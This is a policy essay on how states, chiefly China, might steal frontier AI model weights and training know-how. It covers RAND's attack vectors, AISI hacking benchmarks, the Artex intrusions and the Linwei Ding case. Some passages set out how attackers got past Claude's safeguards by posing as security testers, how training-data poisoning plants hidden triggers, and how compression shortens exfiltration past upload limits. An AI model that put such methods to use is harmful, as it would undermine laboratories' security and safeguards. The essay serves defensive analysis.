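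A state can also try more than once. If a single operation has a 10% chance of success, ten independent ones have a chance of

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

that at least one succeeds. Real attempts on the same laboratory would not be independent, since a laboratory that catches the first intruder will be more careful afterwards. But one it doesn't catch may teach the attacker something.

RAND judged that eight of the 38 attack vectors were probably infeasible for attackers up to the level of criminal syndicates (OC1 to OC3) but feasible for leading state-level attackers (OC4 or OC5). A company could therefore be well protected against criminals without having defended against any of those eight.

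The experts generally agreed that insiders were a major risk and deserved a lot of effort. They also mostly agreed about what OC1 to OC3 could do, but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, the classes that matter for theft by a state. They disagreed most about whether an attacker could have a large supply of software flaws unknown to the software's makers, and about side-channel attacks, which exploit signals that equipment gives off unintentionally. The published scores are rough averages of these opinions, so the scores for state attackers may hide real disagreement.

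RAND thinks its assessment may understate the threat, because some methods are presumably unknown to the experts. Many of the national security experts said that the great majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check that claim, and the experts' work may incline them to expect the worst.

RAND gives another reason, which requires less trust from the reader. Analysts often estimate how hard an attack is by its price, such as $500,000 to buy or develop a way into a popular web browser, but a state agency that already owns such a tool can reuse it for much less. Intruders have also got into organisations that spent heavily on security, including American intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme.

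An OC5 operation could probably get the weights from a company with ordinary security. The leading laboratories have better security, but possibly not enough to stop such an operation. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* cites a Financial Times report that security reviews put both companies at or below the third of RAND's five levels of protection, the level for stopping OC3 operations.

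### Why the size of the file matters

A thief who reaches the weights still has to get them out. RAND counts the size of frontier models as a help to the defender, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than a transfer of a few documents. If $S$ is the size of the file and $B$ is the bandwidth available for sending it out, the copying time is

$$T = \frac{S}{B}.$$

A 10-terabyte model would be ten times the size of Qwen3-Max at one byte per weight. Transferring it at 100 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours, so a thief could start on a Friday evening and finish before anyone came back to work. If the laboratory limited all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the model to about 1.3 megabytes a second, the transfer would take about 90 days, even if the thief used the entire allowance.

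A slow transfer gives the laboratory more time to notice the theft. If the laboratory had a 2% chance of detecting it each day, the thief would have about a 98% chance of finishing a 28-hour transfer undetected, but only about a 16% chance of finishing a 90-day one. The 2% is invented, and a real laboratory's chance might rise sharply if outgoing traffic stayed at its limit for weeks. A long transfer also makes the stolen model less valuable. With a public lead of around half a year, a three-month transfer uses up about half of that lead.

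The limit is easier to apply to some models than to others. At about six bytes a word, 1.3 megabytes a second is enough to send about 200,000 words of plain text every second. That is ample for a model that only a laboratory's staff use. A public service with tens of millions of customers would need more, especially if it also produced images, sound or video. RAND points out that commercial models have to be constantly available online, which restricts how far their owners can isolate them.

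A thief may also be able to shorten the theft by compressing the file. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, would cut 90 days to 45. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports compression above 16 times in tests on small open models. If that worked as well on a frontier model, it would cut 90 days to under 6 and, in the example above, raise the thief's chance of finishing undetected from 16% to almost 90%. A laboratory that relies on upload limits should therefore base them on the smallest useful version of the model. Nobody outside the laboratories has shown publicly how small that is for a frontier model.

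This arithmetic doesn't apply to a thief who doesn't use the network. Ten terabytes fit on a few disks, and RAND's list of attack routes includes physical access, bribery and less secure second copies of the data. An upload limit removes the easiest route for a remote attacker and makes the others more attractive. A Chinese intelligence service would have to use these other routes on American soil, where it has no police powers and the FBI is looking for its agents. RAND observes that a laboratory would have a much harder time protecting its weights in a country whose own intelligence services were willing to operate against it.

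### Chinese capacity and intent

China has many hackers. According to RAND, the former FBI director Christopher Wray implied that it had more than 175,000. That figure is a poor guide to how many could take part in an OC5 operation. Such operations need rare skills, and even the most capable states run them infrequently. For comparison, RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. According to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, the security company CrowdStrike said in June 2026 that hackers affiliated with China had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year.

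The clearest public statements about Chinese intent come from former American officials. On 21 July 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 2001 attacks. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the witnesses expected China to use a range of intelligence methods to steal proprietary AI technology. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said that anyone at the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, would now be looking at frontier model companies.

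H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, told the committee that American counterintelligence, or catching foreign spies, had fallen far behind. He said that after 2001 counterterrorism took resources that could have been used to track China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that many US states were also poorly equipped to follow Chinese spying. If they are right, insiders pose a greater risk than a laboratory's own precautions would suggest, because a company that checks applicants' references still has no means of following a foreign intelligence officer.

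The witnesses at the hearing were former officials arguing for more counterintelligence, and their testimony was not evidence of a particular plan. Defense One reports their reasoning about what a rational spy service would want, supported by China's record elsewhere. American officials have concluded several times that China stole sensitive national security information, notably about military aircraft.

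Other witnesses in 2026 described the motive similarly. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), written testimony from April, calls China a "fast-following adversary" that wants to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. Domino Theory reports that David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told another House committee in June that Beijing had a "whole of society" espionage strategy. He listed lawful purchases of start-ups among the problems the FBI faces.

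Given the testimony, it is reasonable to assume that Chinese intelligence services are interested in the leading laboratories. The testimony does not show whether Beijing considers any model's weights a high enough priority to justify an OC5 operation. A country that is half a year behind and can download good models from its own companies might prefer to use its best hackers for something else.

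### AI systems as attackers

RAND's experts gave their scores in 2024, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. Since then, AI systems have become able to do much of the work of hacking. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI.

AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than that trend. Mythos completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 6 out of 10 attempts,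 and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 out of 10. AISI said at the time that the results did not show how the models would perform against defended company systems.

AISI's next major result, published on 1 December 2026, partly addressed this. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate sections for the company's offices, administrators and researchers, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login, and has to gain administrative control of the research section. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy has no planted route for the model to find.

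AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack its hardened cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier networks.

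A research company's network is a reasonable substitute for a laboratory's, but several conditions made the task easier than a real theft. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI was watching the network and responding to the attack. One built-in Windows protection was off because it worked badly with the simulation. A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The task required only administrative control, so the models never had to send terabytes of data out past an upload limit.

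AISI nevertheless regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve performance. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

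In RAND's terms, AI changes the first four categories in the table most, because they consist largely of skilled computer work. It helps much less with bribing an engineer or entering a building. OC3 may therefore gain the most, since a criminal group can now spend a few hundred dollars on work that used to need a team of specialists. A state that already employs those specialists can work faster and attack many more places at once. Against one well-guarded laboratory, this helps mainly in attacking its suppliers and contractors, which are numerous and often less careful.

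An attacker could get access to such a model in at least two ways. One is to use a public version and get round its safeguards, as the state-sponsored group in Anthropic's 2025 case did with Claude by pretending to do legitimate security testing. The other is to wait for an open-weight model. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on hacking, one of them could solve something like Zero Energy in the first half of 2027.

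### The intrusions of November 2026

Attackers outside the laboratory already use weaker models successfully. In the summer of 2026 a Chinese engineer released Artex, a free program that uses language models to test an organisation's defences by attacking them. He withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used the program against companies and governments since at least August. In some cases they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Artex works with many models, and the FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese ones, especially the cheap DeepSeek Flash family.

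Later that month several American agencies reported intrusions. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found a breach of an unclassified system for analysing news and other public information. The FBI was investigating a hack of its National Crime Information Center, and intruders had reached a payment system at the Agriculture Department. Hackaday (2026) also lists the Treasury's financial crimes unit among the targets and reports no sign so far that the attacks were coordinated. International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) says that Artex is believed to have played a part in the CIA breach, but that the precise method remains unclear.

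Any link to China is preliminary. On 4 December, The New York Times reported that American officials were "more confident" that hackers affiliated with China had carried out the CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department intrusions, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool*. None of the agencies had publicly said who was responsible, and the Chinese embassy denied the accusation. Gulf News points out that the FBI, in its alert, neither connected Artex to these breaches nor blamed China for them. Artex's author is Chinese, but that does not prove China was responsible, because anyone could download the program.

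The evidence is somewhat better for other Artex attacks, though it comes from companies. In October, CrowdStrike said that a group connected to China had used Artex against more than 200 organisations, including American semiconductor and defence companies. Microsoft said that Artex's users included Salt Typhoon, the group that the American government blames for a long intrusion into American telephone networks.

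These campaigns show that attackers can now try to break into many targets quickly, but they are weaker evidence about how easily a state could steal model weights. The affected CIA system was unclassified, and the reports name no AI laboratory among the victims. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025) reports that only a few of the attempts in Anthropic's 2025 case succeeded. An attacker who wants customer data can take it from whichever victims are easiest to breach, while a thief who wants a particular model has to breach the systems that hold it.

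### AI on the defender's side

Laboratories are better placed than most organisations to use AI to protect themselves. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* expects the worst trouble at hospitals, schools and other frequent targets with few resources. A frontier laboratory has money, engineers and, usually, a stronger model than the attacker's. It can test its own network's defences with that model before anyone else has access to it. A daily attempt would cost about $61,000 a year at $168 each, the median cost of a Zero Energy run, though a real laboratory's network is far larger than AISI's simulation.

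Automated attackers also leave traces that defenders can learn to recognise. In November 2026 an attacker inserted malicious code into a Microsoft software package that programmers download about 41,000 times a week. The attacker's AI tool identified itself by name and posted its progress on a public web page, where researchers at the security company Wiz could follow it, according to Hackaday. They found only three real victims. Two other security companies noticed that four different AI attack programs all used the same disposable email service to open accounts, without being instructed to. A careful state would presumably avoid such mistakes in an important operation.

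AI may help against human spies too. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told the July hearing that AI allows new kinds of analysis for detecting human intelligence operations. The FBI's cyber strategy, quoted by CyberScoop, includes plans to use AI to sort large amounts of data, map attackers' infrastructure and support attribution. These are plans and expectations, with no published results comparable to AISI's.

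Encryption protects both stored weights and the logins of people authorised to use them, but it may become weaker over time. In early December the National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. A joint statement with other officials added that the danger was not immediate or widespread. Laboratories would have to replace vulnerable encryption methods before an attacker could exploit them.

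For now, fixing security flaws probably holds laboratories back more than finding them. A laboratory's own model can find a flaw overnight, but someone still has to fix it without breaking the systems that researchers need. The NCSC advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, and to take old systems offline if they cannot scan and update them.

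## Can training know-how be stolen, and what is it worth?

A spy can learn how a laboratory trains its models without touching the machines that hold the weights. RAND has studied this problem separately. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the core of training know-how, meaning the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve an AI system. It excludes weights, raw data, chips and anything already public, unless a company has developed a public idea into its own private version.

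Some insights concern the design of a model before training. The best-known example is the transformer, the architecture behind almost all large language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Other insights improve an existing model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Others make a finished model cheaper to run, for example by storing its weights in fewer bits.

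Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a thief who learned of RLHF before its publication. The thief could have improved every language model it trained from then on, even though it would not have obtained a working model. They therefore think some insights are worth more strategically than any single model. A thief without the compute, data and engineers to use an idea could still sell it to someone who has them.

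### Why know-how leaks

The RAND team consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and listed 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as for weights. Most of the vectors are also the same, but human intelligence, physical access, and unusual access to data or networks (which includes watching and listening) account for 25 of the 44, compared with 15 of the 38 for weights.

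Six vectors are new: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

Some of the best ideas in AI take only a few sentences to explain, so people can pass them on in conversation, which is impossible with a terabyte of weights. Workshop participants said that an idea like the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Upload limits don't protect such ideas either. A limit of 1.3 megabytes a second would delay the theft of a very large model by months, but a 50-kilobyte design document could be uploaded in about 0.04 seconds.

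A laboratory can keep its weights on a few servers and ban copies on laptops, but a single training method may exist in code, in documents, in chats about why an earlier version failed, and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. The Slack messages that Cathedral's agents reached at Anthropic may have included descriptions of such methods.

The experts rated several of the vectors as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampering with open-source software. These attacks succeed mainly because of defenders' mistakes. An AI programming assistant that can read all of a laboratory's code is also a risk, because it may show employees things they are not permitted to see.

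### Five security levels and compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, one for each of the five classes of attacker. Each level requires the measures of the levels below it, as well as RAND's measures for protecting weights at the same level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, private test versions of models |
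| ISL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Informal need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, labelled documents, no personal devices for AI research, monitoring of unusual staff behaviour |
| ISL4 | Routine operations of leading state agencies | Encryption between compartments, two-person access to the most sensitive insights, no AI programming assistants that run elsewhere |
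| ISL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Isolated and shielded buildings, no remote work, nobody in more than one top compartment |

Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to the groups they need. It is the central measure because a laboratory can't reduce the places where know-how sits to a handful of servers, but can reduce how much each place or person gives away. Suppose 1,000 researchers all know everything and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year. The chance that at least one of them leaks is

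$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 employees who each have a 0.1% chance of leaking what they know. If it divides them into ten compartments of 100, the chance of a leak from any particular compartment falls to about 10%, and one disloyal employee can no longer give away everything. The 0.1% is invented, and real compartments would overlap because some managers and engineers need to see several.

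Compartments slow research, because new ideas in AI often come from combining work on data, architecture and training, which is impossible if the researchers can't talk to each other. The RAND team expects ISL3 to cause noticeable friction and ISL4 and ISL5 to change how a laboratory operates. Its experts agreed on the value of compartments but disagreed about the most disruptive measures. Most on both sides accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they could not settle whether a given company's secrets were worth the expense.

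### What two years of secrets would be worth

Better methods let a developer get the same result from less compute. The RAND report uses an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If $h$ is the halving time and one side has $t$ months of progress that the other doesn't know about, its secrets multiply the effect of its compute by

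$$2^{t/h}.$$

Two years of secrets are then worth as much as a $2^{24/8} = 8$-fold increase in compute. The United States has 77% of the world's compute and China has 12%, a ratio of about 6.4. A country with 6.4 times as much compute as its rival but methods two years older would therefore have only 80% as much effective compute.

Stealing two years of secrets would not necessarily put China ahead. If the United States had both advantages, its effective lead in compute would start at $6.4 \times 8$, or about 51. A complete theft would remove the factor of 8, because both countries would then know the same methods, but the factor of 6.4 would remain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) similarly points out that a tenfold gap in compute between two laboratories is still tenfold if both adopt the same trick and benefit equally.

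The halving time is also uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the source of the estimate, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, equivalent to a halving time of six months.

| Halving time | Value of six months of secrets | Value of two years of secrets |
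|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.3 | 28 |
| 6 months (Amodei's guess) | 2.0 | 16 |
| 8 months | 1.7 | 8 |
| 14 months | 1.3 | 3.3 |

At the slow end of the range, even two years of secrets are worth only about half of the compute ratio. The number of months matters just as much, and two years is probably too high. Publicly released American models were around half a year ahead in 2026. Part of that lead comes from compute, so the know-how may be less than six months ahead. Secrets about unreleased models would add something to that.

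Moonshot AI's results also suggest that Chinese developers are less than two years behind in know-how. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 five months later with about an eleventh of the training compute. At the eight-month rate, five months of progress would have cut the compute needed by only a third. Moonshot may have had help from distillation or tuned its model for the tests, and Epoch's figure for GPT-5's compute is speculative. Still, a company two years behind, whose methods needed eight times as much compute, would have struggled to get that result.

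Some methods also help some laboratories more than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 in small experiments and explained only a small part of the estimated gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute. Epoch AI concludes that such innovations favour companies with a lot of compute. A thief who copies a method from a much larger laboratory may therefore benefit less from it than that laboratory does. The paper also suggests that progress is uneven, so one two-year period may bring an advance as important as the transformer and another only minor improvements.

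Epoch AI doubts that copying in general helps laboratories with little compute enough to close a tenfold gap. One of its reasons is that American companies also learn from Chinese ones, whose papers they read and whose open models they can study. DeepSeek, for example, published GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. This reason applies less to theft, since a spy takes secrets without sharing any in return. But Chinese openness also means that American laboratories already have much of what their Chinese competitors know, so the know-how that only one side has is mostly American.

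Stolen know-how could also let a laboratory skip experiments, which the calculation above leaves out. Laboratories spend most of their compute on trying out ideas. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model, but that excluded all earlier research, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. To take invented shares, suppose a laboratory uses a quarter of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If stolen notes let it skip half of the experiments, it could use the freed compute to make its final runs two and a half times as large. A list of ideas that failed might save a poorer laboratory as much as a list of ideas that worked.

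A thief would still need time to train a new model, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI uses three months as an example. After a single theft, the gap in know-how would start to open again as soon as the leader made new discoveries, so an insider who stays in place would be worth more to a state than one large download.

### Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft of know-how from an American AI company was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He worked on software that helped graphics chips run AI programs efficiently in Google's data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued until May 2023. He copied text from Google's documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into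 PDF files and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train AI: its own AI chips (TPUs), its systems of graphics chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They did not include the weights or the training recipe of Google's Gemini models. Much of what they described is closer to chip design than to what RAND calls an insight. Export controls would also have made it hard for a Chinese company to get chips made from the TPU designs.

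Reports differ on the amount stolen. Prosecutors put the total at more than 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, according to The Wire China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the government said 105 of the documents were trade secrets. At trial, prosecutors referred to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, which probably make up those 105 documents.

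In June 2022, less than a month after the uploads began, the head of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent that winter in China and met investors for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. In November he pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing run by MiraclePlus, a start-up programme. A Zhisuan document from that month mentioned Google's computing platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

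Google noticed further uploads from China in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files. Meanwhile, a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office to make it look as though he was in California. Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Three days after he resigned, Google learned of his Beijing pitch. It searched its logs and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before and which nobody had recognised as theft.

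On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The defence had argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents and that there was no proof that anyone had used them commercially, as Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports.

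Under American law, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, agent or state-controlled body. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News. But on 20 August he threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's finding that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government.

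Timing also counted against the prosecution. In an order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Chhabria asks what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, the period of the charges. The indictment's main evidence of a link to the state dates from November and December 2023, months after the uploads for which prosecutors charged Ding. It includes a presentation citing Chinese government policy, a memo about selling to state bodies, and Ding's application to a government talent programme, in which he promised to help China build computing infrastructure at an international level.

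The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the guideline range of zero to six months, and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that he must also pay over $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittals, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

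The case is good evidence that one engineer could take a large amount of know-how from a company with extensive monitoring, but we can infer little from it about how a Chinese intelligence service operates. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and Ding advertised his access to Google's technology to investors. A trained spy would be harder to catch, so the cases that reach court probably over-represent careless thieves.

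### Theft, hiring and publication

Older cases of engineers taking AI secrets mostly concern self-driving cars. Anthony Levandowski, who left Google's self-driving project before joining Uber, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret from the project. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer, pleaded guilty in 2022 to taking secrets from Apple's car project as he prepared to join the Chinese carmaker Xpeng.

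Companies that train language models have begun to sue over the same thing. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI, with permission to amend it, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI itself had done anything wrong. These disputes are between American rivals and have no apparent link to China, but they suggest that companies think departing staff take information valuable enough to sue over.

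Most know-how moves between companies legally. American trade-secret law allows a competitor to discover a method independently or work it out by studying a product, and California bars most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a rival. Engineers may use their general skill in a new job but not their old employer's secrets, though the two are often hard to tell apart. Chinese companies can therefore gain years of experience lawfully by hiring from American ones. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, went to ByteDance in 2025, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent.

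Hiring, however, probably benefits the United States more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

A rival can also learn a lot from a product announcement, because knowing that something works helps it decide where to look. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), several laboratories followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, even though little information was public. A secret that rivals would soon discover anyway is worth only the months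 they save by stealing it. A prosecutor who finds a similar method in a Chinese model also can't infer theft from the similarity alone.

### What documents leave out

Some scholars of technology doubt that stolen documents are worth much without the people who wrote them, because experts also rely on tacit knowledge, practical skill that they can't fully write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with someone from a laboratory that already had a working one. Andrea and Mauro Gilli similarly argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern military aircraft are so complex that China could not match American ones by stealing designs.

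The argument applies only partly to AI. A stolen jet-engine drawing doesn't contain the skill of the people who cast the turbine blades, whereas stolen training code already works as designed. But large training runs also need practical skill, because chips fail, training becomes unstable, and engineers have to decide whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery. Code written for Google's TPUs also won't run on Huawei's chips without a lot of rewriting.

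How much this protects a laboratory depends on who the thief is. A new company like Zhisuan might be unable to use most of what it stole. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI already employ people who have trained strong models, and they could probably use a few pages about a better method. The quick imitations of o1 support this, since experienced teams needed very little information to produce them. Documents are therefore most useful to the companies closest to the frontier, which might soon have found the method without them.

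AI agents may weaken the protection further. An engineer who tries twenty settings may write down only the one that worked, while an agent can leave a log of all twenty, with its reasons. The attacker who used Cursor's stolen key in October 2026 copied records of this kind from coding sessions. As agents run more of the experiments in AI laboratories, more of the know-how that used to exist only in researchers' heads will be in files that someone can copy.

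## What would China gain from a stolen model?

Someone who steals weights gets a finished model, while someone who steals know-how still has to pay for a training run. The value of a stolen model depends on its use. A hacking unit could benefit from running a few copies, but automating office work would take many thousands, which would need chips that China already uses for its own models. The gain also shrinks with time, because Chinese laboratories would eventually build something as good themselves.

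### Getting the copy to run

A system like Claude Mythos consists of more than weights. Interconnects' April 2026 essay *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* lists two other parts: the harness, which is software that gives the model tools it can use, and the chips and software for inference. The essay's guess is that such a model has about 8 trillion weights and would need around 100 Nvidia H100 chips to run, costing about $10,000 a day.

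The number of chips needed to run the model depends mostly on memory. At one byte per weight, the file takes up 8 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 100 chips can only just hold it. They might run it very slowly, and a thief who wanted quick answers would need more. The Chinese state could easily find even several hundred, because smugglers have probably brought in the equivalent of hundreds of thousands.

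Running a stolen model on Huawei's chips would take more work than running it on Nvidia's. DeepSeek trains its models in an 8-bit number format that Huawei's Ascend 910C doesn't support, so it converts them to a different 8-bit format before running them there, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. A thief could convert a stolen model in the same way, or avoid the conversion by using smuggled Nvidia chips.

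The thief also has to know the model's design, some of which can be worked out from the weights file. In an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant explained that the file lists every block of numbers with its size and often its name. If the model uses a standard activation function (a simple formula applied between layers), the thief can try the common ones and see which works best. Another participant guessed that working out the rest could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas went into the design. Getting Google's open model Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from. But the same participant thought the question unrealistic, because a thief who can reach the weights can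 very likely take some of the code too.

These clues help less with building the next model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that the weights reveal little about how the developer works beyond the architecture. He makes an exception for a model trained on the developer's internal documents, since the thief could ask it for the secrets. A reader of the essay doubted that current models could reveal much about their own training. Reading the clues takes almost no compute, but a laboratory would have to train a new model to benefit from them.

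### Hacking and military work

China's models are weaker at hacking than one would expect from their general scores. In July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world, but AISI and CAISI jointly found that its hacking skills were significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A stolen American model would therefore probably improve China's hacking more than most of its other work.

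In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) argued that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that this was changing. Leading models had begun to give an advantage in cyber operations. Anthropic had also kept Mythos from the public, so China could not buy an account to try it and, he said, would have to steal the model to find out what it could do.

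Compute would hardly limit this use. Ten systems of 100 H100s each would need 1,000 chips, about 0.05% of the two million H100 equivalents that China may have, and would cost roughly $100,000 a day. The thief would also have to remove the model's safeguards and would need skilled operators, which China has.

The flaws that a stolen model finds don't stay useful for long if defenders search with the same model. Anthropic's partners do this with Mythos, but repairs are slow to reach the systems that need them. Lohn points out that attackers can study a published repair to identify the flaw, then attack whoever hasn't installed the repair. He also mentions that American AI companies hold lists of thousands of unfixed flaws. A spy who copied such a list would get some of the benefit of a stolen model without needing weights or chips.

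Setup time varies much more for military uses. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, says that the Chinese military already uses American open-weight models and would probably use stolen ones too. An analyst could ask a stolen model about intercepted messages or weapons physics in the first week. Building it into a drone or a command system would require military data and a lot of testing. If that took a year, a Chinese model might be as good as the stolen one by then.

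The military would also have to trust the model. Lohn cites research showing that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. He says the Chinese government already worries about triggers and foreign worldviews in AI systems, and would know that code leaked from Anthropic contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product. Trust matters less for hacking, because the operators can see whether an attack worked.

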